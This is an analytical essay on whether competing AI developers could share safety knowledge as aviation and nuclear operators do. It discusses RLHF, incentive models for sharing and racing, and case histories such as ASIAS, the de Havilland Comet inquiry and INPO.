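# Whether AI safety knowledge can be separated from capability know-how, as in aviation and nuclear power

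## What would it mean to separate safety knowledge from capability know-how?

Airlines and aircraft makers tell their competitors about accidents, faults and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). Nuclear power operators do much the same. For some years, researchers have asked whether competing developers of advanced AI could share what they learn about safety in a similar way. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) drew four lessons for AI from aviation and four from nuclear power.

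One explanation for the openness of aviation and nuclear power is that sharing safety knowledge put companies at little competitive disadvantage. An airline that learns why another airline's crew misread an instrument can avoid the same mistake, but it can't charge more for a ticket. On this account, companies' safety knowledge was separate from what they competed on, so they could share it without giving up their commercial advantages.

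*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, applies the idea to AI. It describes some safety advances as offering "minimal competitive edge" and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. It adds that research on managing AI's risks is often an area of mutual interest, "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property". The size of that exception depends on how much AI safety research has commercial value.

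### Why AI may be different

The usual reply to the aviation comparison is that the techniques for making AI systems safe also make them better products. This argument rests mostly on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. People who make the argument often cite three kinds of this research.

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model towards outputs that people prefer. People compare or rate the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely.
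- A reward model is a model that learns to predict which outputs people would rate higher. Developers use its predictions as the score in further training, so they don't have to ask a person about every answer.
- Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. They might look, for instance, for internal activity that distinguishes a lie from an honest mistake.

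RLHF is the best example in support of the reply. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that all of the leading AI companies use it, and quotes OpenAI as saying that it makes its models "safer, more helpful, and more aligned". *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), which reviews companies' incentives, says that RLHF helps with reputation and regulation by making offensive answers less likely, but that its largest benefit is a model that is much more helpful to interact with. So a company would want RLHF even if it had no interest in preventing catastrophes. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes this point in terms of the "alignment tax", the performance or money that a developer gives up to make a model safer. Developers might not use some safety techniques because they are unwilling to accept this loss, but that is no obstacle to RLHF.

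The online essay *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* goes further, arguing that AI companies use RLHF because competition requires it and listing ten other results in which alignment work brought a competitive advantage. The essay is making a case for investment, so we would expect it to list successes, and the list doesn't show how common they are. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* found a lot of variation even among techniques that build on human feedback. Debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge, was still too undeveloped in 2024 to improve any product. The reply therefore seems right about RLHF, but how far it applies to other techniques is an empirical question.

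Where the reply does hold, it makes disclosure an awkward choice. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) called on companies to disclose some details of their large RLHF training runs, so that outsiders could check their safety practices and work on the technique's flaws. It acknowledged in the same passage that publishing details critical to a model's capabilities might spread the technology in unwanted ways.

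### What counts as safety knowledge

Safety knowledge is information that helps prevent a technology from causing harm, including accident reports and design and training methods. Capability know-how is information that helps build a system that performs better, costs less or sells more. Some information, such as an RLHF method, is both.

Roughly, the law protects information as a trade secret when it has commercial value because competitors don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The subject doesn't matter, so a recipe for cheaper training and a test for dangerous behaviour can both qualify. When a company refuses to share something because it is a trade secret, outsiders learn that the company values the secrecy, but not whether the information concerns safety.

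Separation can also be difficult in practice. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, suggested that AI companies collaborate on safety research through shared benchmarks, shared datasets and joint work on formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified). But they observed that ideas, results, datasets and code can be hard to disentangle from a company's product plans and technical infrastructure. An idea might be harmless to share while the code that implements it exposes much of the company's training system.

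### Two questions inside one

"Can safety knowledge be separated?" runs together two questions that have different answers.

1. Does the knowledge that makes a system safer also make it perform better? The extent to which it does is the technical overlap.
2. If the knowledge improves a rival's product, how much does the company that shared it lose? That loss is the competitive cost of sharing.

Engineers can answer the first question by experiment. The second is about who the customers in a market are, how easily they switch, and how close the rivals are to one another.

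High technical overlap and high competitive harm can each occur without the other. The basic method of RLHF has a large overlap, but every leading company already has the method, so a company that explains it again reveals nothing new to them. Explaining an unpublished improvement to it would. Two companies that sell to different customers could also swap methods that improve both of their products without losing sales.

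The opposite case, competitive harm with no technical overlap, is less obvious. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models it mathematically. An AI company finds evidence that its model has a dangerous ability and considers warning the public. The warning contains no technical instructions or performance figures. But dangerous abilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so a rival that reads the warning may infer that it is falling behind, and speed up. Ding's example is Anthropic's disclosure in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The disclosure alerted defenders that they had patching to do, but it also showed competitors that Anthropic had built a model that could find such vulnerabilities. Anthropic published some benchmark results at the same time, so the example doesn't fully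 match the mathematical model, and Ding says that public records can't establish whether the disclosure changed OpenAI's release schedule.

### When sharing pays

A company can have good reason to share information even when doing so puts it at some competitive disadvantage. Nuclear operators have a saying, which an AI developer working with the industry repeated to Power Magazine: "An accident at any plant is an accident at every plant." The reasoning is that each operator loses when another has an accident, because the public and the regulators react against the whole industry. Unlike the explanation about competitive advantage, this one doesn't depend on whether the shared information is commercially useful.

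Put the two considerations together and there is a simple condition. A company gains by sharing if

cut in the rival's accident probability × the company's own loss from such an accident > profit lost to a better rival.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety method would cut the probability of a serious accident at a rival by 2 percentage points, and that such an accident would cost the company $5 billion through lost customers and new restrictions. The expected gain from sharing the method is 0.02 × $5 billion, or $100 million. If the method does nothing for the rival's sales, the company keeps that whole gain. If the method also improves the rival's product, the company still benefits from sharing as long as it loses less than $100 million in profit. A loss of $300 million would leave it $200 million worse off. To justify a loss that large, the method would have to cut the accident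 probability by more than 6 points, or an accident would have to cost the company more than $15 billion.

The $5 billion is the least certain number here, because a rival's accident can also send customers to the company's own product, which makes the loss small or even turns it into a gain. The nuclear saying holds only where outsiders blame the whole industry. AI companies might be in that position after a disaster, when governments restrict everyone's models, but not after an embarrassing failure of one chatbot, when users try another.

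Ding's model contains a more careful version of the condition. A company issues a warning when

L × (σ − d·x) ≥ k + J·x − s.

L is the company's loss from an accident. The warning lets defenders cut the accident probability by σ. With probability x, the rival responds by accelerating, which raises the accident probability by d and causes the company a competitive loss of J. The cost of preparing the warning is k, and s is any outside reward for issuing it. Unlike the simple condition, the left side accounts for the possibility that sharing speeds up the race and so makes an accident more likely. The model also predicts that companies with an advanced lead stay quiet more often, because they have more to lose from pursuit. In a numerical example with chosen parameters, they report 18% of their dangerous findings and the others report 28%. Ding studies warnings about hazards, so these figures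 don't carry over to the sharing of safety methods, but the leaders' reason for staying quiet seems to apply there too.

### What changes when rivals can share back

So far the company has been giving knowledge away. In practice it would hope to get something in return. Askell and colleagues analyse this kind of situation as a game between two companies that can each cooperate or defect. In their paper, to cooperate is to keep up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, but the same reasoning works for sharing. If p is the probability that the other company cooperates, it is rational to cooperate when

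p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

The payoffs are a when both cooperate, b when the company cooperates alone, c when it takes advantage of the other's cooperation, and d when neither cooperates. In the formula, five things make cooperation more likely: more trust (a higher p), a bigger shared gain (a higher a), less harm from cooperating alone (a higher b), less gain from taking advantage of the other (a lower c), and a worse outcome if neither cooperates (a lower d). OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a plain-language summary of the paper, illustrates the last of these with the US nuclear industry, which created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident to evaluate plants.

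To fit the earlier illustration into this game, suppose that both companies hold a method like the one above, that an accident at either company costs each of them $5 billion, and that the $300 million one company loses goes to the other as profit. Each company's payoffs, in millions of dollars, are then:

| | Rival shares | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Company shares | +200 | −200 |
| Company withholds | +400 | 0 |

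If both companies share, the competitive effects cancel out and each is left with two $100 million safety gains, which both prefer to mutual silence. But whatever its rival does, a company does $200 million better by withholding, so in a single round neither shares. Trusting the rival to share doesn't help, because a company certain that its rival will share still does better by withholding. If the rival will share only if the company does, however, sharing is the better choice once the chance that the rival will reciprocate exceeds 50%.

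If sharing has no competitive cost, the problem disappears. Sharing is then worth $100 million to the company whatever its rival does, so the company needs neither trust nor an agreement. If the older industries' safety knowledge really did give competitors no advantage, their openness therefore shows little about whether AI companies could share knowledge that does.

Companies also interact repeatedly, and Askell and colleagues note that repeated problems of this sort are generally easier to solve because each side can retaliate. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two AI companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop. The threat of a future race can lead both to hold back now. But racing at full speed is also a stable outcome, even when safety research advances almost as fast as the companies can advance.

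### The free-rider problem

The sharing condition includes only the company's own losses. Most of the harm from a serious accident would fall on other people, and a company that bears only part of the harm will invest too little in preventing it. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. The fault endangered both the drivers, who were customers, and pedestrians, who had no say in the purchase.

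Suppose the accident in the illustration does $50 billion of harm, of which the company bears $5 billion. Cutting its probability by 2 percentage points is worth $1 billion to everyone together and $100 million to the company. The company won't spend $300 million on the cut, or give up $300 million in profit by sharing how to achieve it, even though the benefit to everyone is more than three times as large.

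A company can wait for somebody else to pay for safety research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that this research has large upfront costs and that its benefits spill over to others, so companies probably do too little exploratory work. Once a safety method exists, it is better for more companies to have it. But if every company expects to receive the others' methods for free, each has less reason to develop its own.

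Competition can make the shortfall worse. Askell and colleagues describe a race to the bottom in which one company cuts its spending on safety to move faster and the others follow to keep up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three competing AI labs, each of which counts only its share of the common danger but keeps the whole benefit of moving faster. Ending the contest for commercial leadership closes, on average, 65% of the gap between the racing pace and the pace the labs would choose together. The remaining third or so comes from the harm each lab ignores, so in this model the contest for leadership speeds up the labs more than ignoring shared harm does.

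None of this makes underinvestment inevitable. Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but they acknowledge that it may not. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that whether a company underinvests in safety depends on its place in the supply chain. The provider of the underlying model may invest too little because it doesn't collect the full value of its safety work. Competition generally pushes the firms that build products on the model to invest more than would maximise the industry's profits.

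Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which have strong incentives to hurry, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure make established industries pay for more of the harm they cause. But liability for a company's own accidents does little to encourage sharing, because the sharing condition depends on what the company loses when a rival has an accident. A mutual insurer, owned by the companies it insures, would increase that loss directly, because every member would pay towards every other member's accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that requiring AI companies to join one would in effect make them partners in a joint venture on safety research.

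## How did aviation come to share safety information among rivals?

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew and air traffic control had misunderstood each other. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake there and narrowly missed the mountain. The United pilots told their company, but there was no mechanism for passing the information to other airlines (NASA, 2021). United had sent a correction to its own crews, according to Dennis Murphy, an airline pilot writing for Econlib, but TWA had no access to it.

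The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a safety reporting programme in 1975. After six months nobody had filed a report. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the airline pilots' union told the FAA that the reports had to go to someone else and suggested NASA, which does aviation research as well as space research and can't punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA pays for it and grants reporters legal protection, and NASA runs it. The first obstacle to sharing was therefore mainly pilots' fear of their regulator rather than competition between airlines.

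### From a pilot's report to a warning

Suppose a crew begins its take-off run with the flaps retracted. Flaps are wing panels that give extra lift at low speed, and an airliner that tries to take off without extending them may crash. A warning sounds and the crew stops in time.

One of the pilots sends NASA a report. NASA's reporting system also takes reports from air traffic controllers, cabin crew, maintenance technicians and others, and has received over 2 million since 1976, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System*. A federal regulation, which NASA (2016) quotes, bars the FAA from using the report to punish anyone, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, the pilot can still escape a penalty by meeting certain conditions. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists these conditions, including that the pilot reported within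 10 days and that the FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules during the previous five years.

Next, the report goes to a small team of former pilots, controllers and other specialists. An old InvestigateWest article describes about ten of them working part-time. They looked at every report within three days but could fully process only about 20%, which involved contacting the pilot, writing a summary and posting it in a public database. NASA's analysts remove identifying details before they release anything. They issue alerts about urgent hazards and use the other reports for a newsletter and research. By the time it had collected 1.4 million reports, NASA had issued over 6,000 alerts and had never revealed who filed a report.

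The pilot can also report the incident to the airline, where a committee of company, union and FAA representatives reviews it. Airlines pool reports of this kind through a second system, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which the FAA and the industry launched in 2007. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that does research for the US government, helps to run it and looks after the data. As ASIAS describes the process, the flap incident would go through these steps:

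1. ASIAS takes in the written report, strips out names and other identifying details, and combines it with data from the aircraft's flight recorder and from air traffic surveillance.
2. Analysts search for similar events across the industry. One attempt at one airline looks like carelessness, while the same mistake at a dozen airlines might point to a confusing checklist.
3. A working group makes a first evaluation and takes it to a joint government and industry team, which decides whether to enter the problem in a national register and study it further.
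4. Safety teams develop voluntary fixes. For airlines, this is the job of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), in which industry, labour and government work together.
5. ASIAS keeps measuring the risk, to see whether the fix works. Each airline can also compare its own figures with an industry norm.

The flap example has a real counterpart in a 2014 FAA alert about take-offs with no flaps. According to ASIAS, it was the first FAA alert to draw on ASIAS information. An earlier analysis, of the cockpit warnings that sound when an aircraft gets too close to the ground, led CAST to adopt three fixes. The fixes are voluntary, but FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* explains that inspectors check whether each airline has assessed the risks that CAST and ASIAS identified, and may put an airline that hasn't under closer surveillance.

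An airline can learn only a limited amount about a particular rival from this system. Each airline owns the data it submits, and no other participant has direct access to it. In the early years, the data stayed with the airlines. Flight Safety Foundation describes analysts running queries across private servers and getting back combined results. Airlines talk more openly at regular meetings called InfoShare, where they discuss hazards and the practices that help, but in the everyday system they send confidential data to an intermediary and get averages back.

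Safety information seems to have had some competitive value. ASIAS promises its members that MITRE has no commercial interest in their data and will respect their intellectual property. These promises would be odd if a rival could do nothing with the data. Detailed flight records might, for example, reveal how an airline saves fuel. The arrangement seems to have reduced the competitive risk of sharing.

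### How much safer did sharing make flying?

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) dates from 1997. According to Bozin's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team*, the airlines' trade association, Boeing and the pilots' union founded a team that January to coordinate their safety work. In the same year, two national commissions called for an 80% cut in the accident rate within ten years. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that government and industry experts then formed joint teams to pursue that goal.

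The result usually cited is that the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. NHTSA (2016), the US road safety regulator, credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", which is more careful than some accounts that credit CAST with the whole fall.

Flying was also getting safer long before CAST. According to a study reported by Flight Safety Foundation, the worldwide risk that a passenger dies on a flight fell by nearly three-quarters, from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 1.3 million in 1988–1997, before CAST could have had much effect. The risk has roughly halved every ten years (Werfelman, 2024, *Steady Improvement*). If the US had followed that trend, its risk would have fallen by about 50% between 1998 and 2008, but it fell by 83%. CAST may well explain some of the difference, but the comparison is rough because the two figures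 measure different things and a handful of crashes can swing the US figure for a single year.

The 83% is weak evidence for the value of pooling confidential data, because ASIAS began only in 2007, at the very end of the period. CAST did not adopt until 2014 its first fixes based entirely on ASIAS data, with no accident or incident to prompt them. For most of the decade, then, CAST was working largely from things that had already gone wrong, and investigators publish the causes of accidents anyway. The rivals mainly worked together by agreeing on which fixes to adopt, and the 83% is decent evidence for that kind of cooperation.

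### Why airlines lose little

Large airlines mostly fly the same few aircraft types, from Boeing and Airbus, so when one airline finds a part that wears out early, its rivals have that part too. The airline can't fix the design itself, so it has to tell the manufacturer, which has good reason to warn its other customers. Reporting the problem doesn't change the airline's routes, fares or schedules.

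An airline can't keep the cause of a crash to itself, because government investigators will look for it and publish what they find. Voluntary sharing mostly adds information about near misses, which outsiders might otherwise never hear about.

A crash at one airline also frightens the passengers of every other airline, according to a 2020 study by Will Hunt at the University of California, Berkeley, *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, which Gupta (2020) summarises under the same title. In terms of the sharing condition set out earlier, an airline's loss from a rival's accident is large, while the profit it loses to a better rival is close to zero.

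Murphy points out that an excellent safety record is a competitive advantage and that the industry spends millions of dollars a year on safety procedures, so one would expect airlines to guard those procedures closely. He attributes their openness to the FAA's move from punishing airlines towards working with them. One of his readers replied that this explains why an airline would be open with the regulator, but not why it would be open with rivals. An airline could attend the meetings, collect everyone else's ideas and keep the best of its own secret. Another reader asked how anybody would know if airlines were doing that.

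I don't think the design of the system answers them.

 

ASIAS collects records of what went wrong, and submission is voluntary, so an airline could share its incidents and still keep a superior training method to itself. CAST also decided early on that airlines would not compete on safety, according to James Higgins, a professor of aviation, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*. Airlines would not have needed this rule if safety could never win customers.

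Hunt's study found a similar restraint among aircraft makers. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, many airlines objected and Airbus withdrew it. Hunt mainly studied how aviation companies adopt AI, partly through interviews with people in the industry. He found that they used it for jobs such as predicting maintenance and planning routes, but held back from using it for flight control. Margins are thin and competition is strong, yet he saw little evidence that competitive pressure would overwhelm safety, and described a gentle race to the top. This is partly because a failure harms the company responsible, as Boeing learned from the 737 MAX crashes, and partly because certification is slow and demanding. The study supports the view that competitors can stay careful under a strict regulator, but it didn't test whether their safety knowledge would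 help a rival build a better aircraft.

### What de Havilland disclosed after the Comet crashes

The structure that keeps an aircraft's passengers alive is also part of the product its maker sells. The British company de Havilland put the first jet airliner, the Comet, into service in May 1952. It cruised at 460 miles per hour, over 100 miles per hour faster than any propeller airliner. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955), the official report on the later crashes, carrying a profitable load at this speed required the Comet to cruise above 35,000 feet, about double the usual height, with as light a structure as possible. The pressure difference across the cabin wall was about 50% greater than in other airliners. Knowing how to make a light cabin survive thousands of flights was therefore both safety knowledge and capability know-how.

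Two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean in January and April 1954, killing 56 people, and the authorities grounded the fleet. The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, put a complete Comet fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to imitate flights. The fuselage failed after the equivalent of 3,060 flights, including its actual flights before the test. The cause was metal fatigue, in which repeated loads open and lengthen a crack.

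De Havilland's own test cabin had lasted 16,000 cycles. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* explains why it outlasted the Comets in service. The company had earlier pumped the same cabin up to twice its working pressure to prove its strength, which made the metal more resistant to fatigue at the most stressed points. The Comets that carried passengers had never had this treatment. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* notes that the first of the two break-ups began at an opening for a radio antenna in the roof, not at the square passenger windows that many accounts blame.

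Rivals could learn all of this from a public inquiry. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter*, published during the hearings, reported that British science had "told the world, without excuse or coverup". The inquiry's printed report gave de Havilland's design pressures and described its tests, and the judge in charge recorded that the company had helped in every way it could. Aerossurance, an aviation consultancy, says the company also published the design lessons in the *de Havilland Gazette* and discussed them with British and overseas organisations. Aerossurance was writing decades later, so there is weaker evidence for what de Havilland volunteered than for what the inquiry made public.

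De Havilland had little to gain by staying silent. The government laboratory had the wreckage and the test results, and the company couldn't sell a redesigned Comet until regulators and airlines believed it had found the fault.

### Did the findings help Boeing overtake the Comet?

According to the FAA, the whole industry learned from the Comet how pressurised fuselages fatigue. In 1956 British rules began to require fatigue tests on a complete cabin that had not already undergone strength tests. De Havilland had made the mistake of using the same cabin for both.

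Boeing's 707 also followed a different design philosophy. De Havilland had given critical parts of the Comet a "safe life", a number of flights after which they would need major repair or replacement. Boeing used "fail-safe" design, in which other parts take over the load if one part cracks, and the structure stops the crack from spreading. To demonstrate this design, Boeing drove two metal blades into a conventional pressurised fuselage, which burst apart, and then five into a 707 fuselage, which only leaked air. Boeing's *Operation Guillotine* records that the company showed film of the tests to airline customers as part of its sales campaign. Periscope Film, a film archive, describes the tests as an effort to prevent break-ups like the Comet's. De Havilland's chief test pilot, John Cunningham, recalled that people from Boeing and its main American rival, Douglas, had privately admitted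 that the same thing would have happened to them if it hadn't happened to de Havilland first.

So the findings were useful to competitors, but the dates suggest that they weren't the main reason de Havilland lost its market. Boeing's president began seriously considering a commercial jet around 1947, according to Fortune's *The Selling of the 707* (1957). Boeing's prototype first flew on 15 July 1954, three weeks after the fuselage failed in the tank and before the public hearings. Boeing had therefore settled the basic shape of the aircraft without the findings, although it had four more years to apply them before the 707 entered service.

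The redesigned Comet 4 began flying passengers across the Atlantic on 4 October 1958, and the 707 followed on 26 October. By then de Havilland had lost four years. Its aircraft was also much smaller than the 707, which was a disadvantage because jets cost so much to run that only big ones were economic, as Fortune explained at the time. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Comet's Tale*, the 707 could carry more than three times as many passengers as the original Comet, and Boeing built 855 of them. De Havilland built 77 of the Comet 4 and its variants.

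The Comet's grounding would have opened the market to Boeing even if de Havilland had published nothing, and the 707 would still have been bigger. But disclosure may have deprived de Havilland of a chance to catch up, which it might have had if Boeing or Douglas had discovered fatigue through crashes of their own. Nobody can measure that loss, but it means de Havilland's safety knowledge did have value to its rivals. They received it through a government inquiry, after de Havilland had already lost most of its lead because of the crashes.

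## Why could nuclear power operators share what they learned?

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December, the electricity companies that ran nuclear plants founded INPO, a non-profit organisation whose board consists mostly of their chief executives. INPO has no legal power over its members, but it pushes them to do better than the law requires. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), issues licences and can shut a plant down.

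The national commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon oil spill later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. Its report, *Lessons Learned* (2011), describes INPO as it was around 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites.

### How INPO inspects a plant

INPO's inspections spread knowledge between plants, because many of the inspectors came from utilities and could use what they had seen when they returned to their own plants. INPO inspected each site every 24 months with a team of about 20 people. About a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks analysing plant data, two weeks at the plant, and a week or two writing and reviewing its report.

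Each November, INPO's president met the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, 40–50% got a 2, and 10–15% got a 3 or a 4. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant the plant would shut down, but INPO hadn't given one since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated the plants with a 1 and didn't mention the others. Utilities sometimes lent staff to a plant that was doing badly.

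The grades also affected what utilities paid for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer, covers its members for damage to their own plants and for interruptions to their power production. Its staff visited INPO's office at least once a year to look at the grades, and it charged sites with better grades lower premiums. No utility had ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably have put its cover at risk.

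INPO also investigates individual events and warns other plants about the ones that could happen to them. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) describes one at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina. In June 1989, poor drainage near a transformer caused an electrical fault. A maintenance crew looking for the fault put a cable in the wrong place, two of the reactor's circulation pumps stopped, and the utility had to shut the reactor down. By the end of September, INPO had sent its members a report that traced the event to a lack of preventive maintenance. By 2010, INPO was posting such lessons on a private website, with the plant's name removed.

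INPO's power over a reluctant member became clear at Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including employees sleeping on the job. The company's response didn't satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and more letters. INPO's concerns led the NRC to order a shutdown. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

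INPO and the regulator worked together in this case, so it's hard to know how much INPO could have achieved alone. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has also accused INPO of inspecting some plants without enough rigour, and has asked whether an industry-funded organisation can be impartial. Utilities funded INPO's 2010 budget of $99 million, each contributing according to how many reactors it owned.

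Still, INPO makes free-riding harder than the airlines' voluntary reporting does. A utility can't easily use other utilities' lessons while hiding its own, because their engineers spend two weeks inside its plant.

### Hostages of each other

Utilities hadn't always cooperated like this. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), his book about INPO, Joseph Rees reported that officials remembered the industry before Three Mile Island as fragmented, with each utility acting like an "island unto itself". *Lessons Learned* quotes his explanation that the industry united partly against a threat from within, "unsafe nuclear utilities". The book's title sums up this argument, which also underlies the operators' saying about an accident at any plant.

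The Three Mile Island accident halted the development of nuclear power in the US, according to a 2010 article in Claims Journal, and that hurt companies that had nothing to do with the accident. Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, told the article's reporter that the industry knows "we sink or swim together".

Rees's argument covers one side of the sharing condition set out earlier, the company's own loss from an accident at a rival. It explains why utilities wanted each other to be safe. But utilities had been exposed to each other's mistakes before 1979, and they had mostly kept to themselves. Presumably the 1979 accident changed how likely they thought a disaster was, or how badly they expected the public to react. The argument also leaves out the other side of the condition, how much a utility lost when its knowledge improved somebody else's plant.

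### Safer plants also produced more electricity

The standard measure of a reactor's performance is its capacity factor, the electricity it produces as a percentage of what it would produce running at full power all the time. A year after Three Mile Island, US reactors ran about 60% of the time, and in the three years to 2010 the industry's capacity factor was above 90%. Using a slightly different measure, Davis and Wolfram (2011) found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that average output rose from 61% of reactors' design capacity in the 1970s to 92% in the 2000s.

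Safety improved over much of the same period. *Lessons Learned* reports far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a radiation accident rate about one-sixth that of the 1980s.

The two improvements are connected. In an automatic shutdown, control rods move rapidly into the core and stop the nuclear reaction, usually because equipment has failed or an operator has made a mistake. Each shutdown is a warning about safety, and the reactor earns nothing until it restarts. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (Picker, 2011), a summary of Davis and Wolfram's study, reports that an extra hour of operation is worth about $120,000 in profit to a typical plant. At that rate, a two-day shutdown costs almost $6 million. A utility that read about Brunswick and improved its maintenance was therefore making its plant both safer and more profitable.

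Nuclear safety knowledge overlapped with capability know-how, since much of what INPO circulated would have helped any operator produce more electricity. The technical overlap wasn't complete, because a utility that stops a healthy reactor to check a suspected fault gives up output for safety.

INPO's share of the improvement is less certain. Utility executives credit INPO with the steady rise in output. Davis and Wolfram note that people usually attribute the rise mainly to learning by doing, as engineers found and fixed the faults in a complicated machine. They also note that output from nuclear plants outside the US followed a similar path in the 1980s and 1990s. INPO may have sped up learning at American utilities by letting them learn from each other's faults, but the utilities would probably have improved a lot without it.

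### Why a better neighbour cost a utility little

When INPO began, a typical US utility had the exclusive right to sell electricity in its area, and regulators set its prices to cover its running costs and provide a return on its investment. Because customers couldn't switch to a neighbouring utility, a utility could, without losing any sales, share a method that raised another plant's output.

This system also gave a utility little financial reason to run its reactors well. If a reactor broke down, the utility used more expensive power stations instead, and regulators usually let it pass the extra cost on to its customers. Because the utility earned about the same whether its capacity factor was high or low, knowing how to raise it was not a very valuable secret.

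Utilities had few design secrets to protect, either. They bought their reactors, and those in Davis and Wolfram's study were of two basic types from four manufacturers. A fault in one utility's valve was likely to matter to others with the same valve. In early 1990, for example, INPO warned its members about a type of relief valve that had been set wrongly at three plants.

Sharing therefore put operators at almost no competitive disadvantage, even though the technical overlap was large. If this explanation is right, operators should have shared less when they competed with each other.

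### What happened when competition arrived

From the late 1990s, many US states let power companies compete to sell electricity in wholesale markets. Utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies between 1999 and 2007. These companies received the market price for their electricity and had no guarantee of recovering their costs.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Regulatory Challenges Arising from Competition in Electricity Markets* (2001) listed "less co-operation among operators" and less safety research as possible results of competition. It warned that regulators might receive less information as some of it became commercially sensitive, and that workers under pressure might not report safety problems. The group of regulators behind it presented these as risks to watch for and thought it was too early to judge the overall effect on safety. They also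 thought competition might make plants safer by encouraging better planning and management.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Effects of Deregulation on Safety* (2001) examined three industries that had already been economically deregulated: American airlines, American railways and British nuclear power. The researchers reviewed published work and interviewed people in the industries. They concluded that an industry could keep a reasonable safety record after deregulation, especially where safety and productivity rise together. But they found some harm to safety in all three, including problems caused by financial pressure, mergers, job cuts and greater use of contractors. Governments had kept their safety rules in all three, so the cases provide little evidence of what competition would do without a safety regulator.

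Only about half of US reactors changed hands, so economists could compare them with the rest. Davis and Wolfram found that deregulation and the mergers that came with it were associated with a 10% increase in operating efficiency, mainly because reactors shut down less often and for less time. Automatic shutdowns also fell, but Davis and Wolfram couldn't rule out chance.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used the same kind of comparison to study safety more closely. She subtracted the change in safety at reactors that utilities kept from the change at those they sold, to remove nationwide trends. Sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. She attributes this to owners improving management and maintenance because a shutdown now cost them a lot of money.

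That result proved fragile. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered problems in the data and methods and found a much smaller improvement in emergency shutdowns. The improvement was no longer statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2014) had already warned that her estimates were noisy, that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, and that the result might not hold with a weaker regulator or at a plant about to close. I think the evidence suggests that competition raised output without detectably harming everyday safety.

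These economists measured output and safety, but not how much companies shared. The most direct evidence that sharing survived is that in about 2010, a decade after the first sales, INPO was still inspecting every site and no utility had left. Some knowledge may have stopped spreading, though. Davis and Wolfram point out that if the new owners' methods had reached the other utilities, output at those utilities' reactors should have risen too, but it stayed roughly flat during the 2000s while the sold reactors kept improving. Exelon, which had made a business of buying reactors, told New Jersey's regulators in 2005 that a company can't learn to run a nuclear plant just by reading procedures. This difference in output could mean that Exelon kept its best methods to itself, that its skill was hard to write down, or that the other utilities had less reason to copy it.

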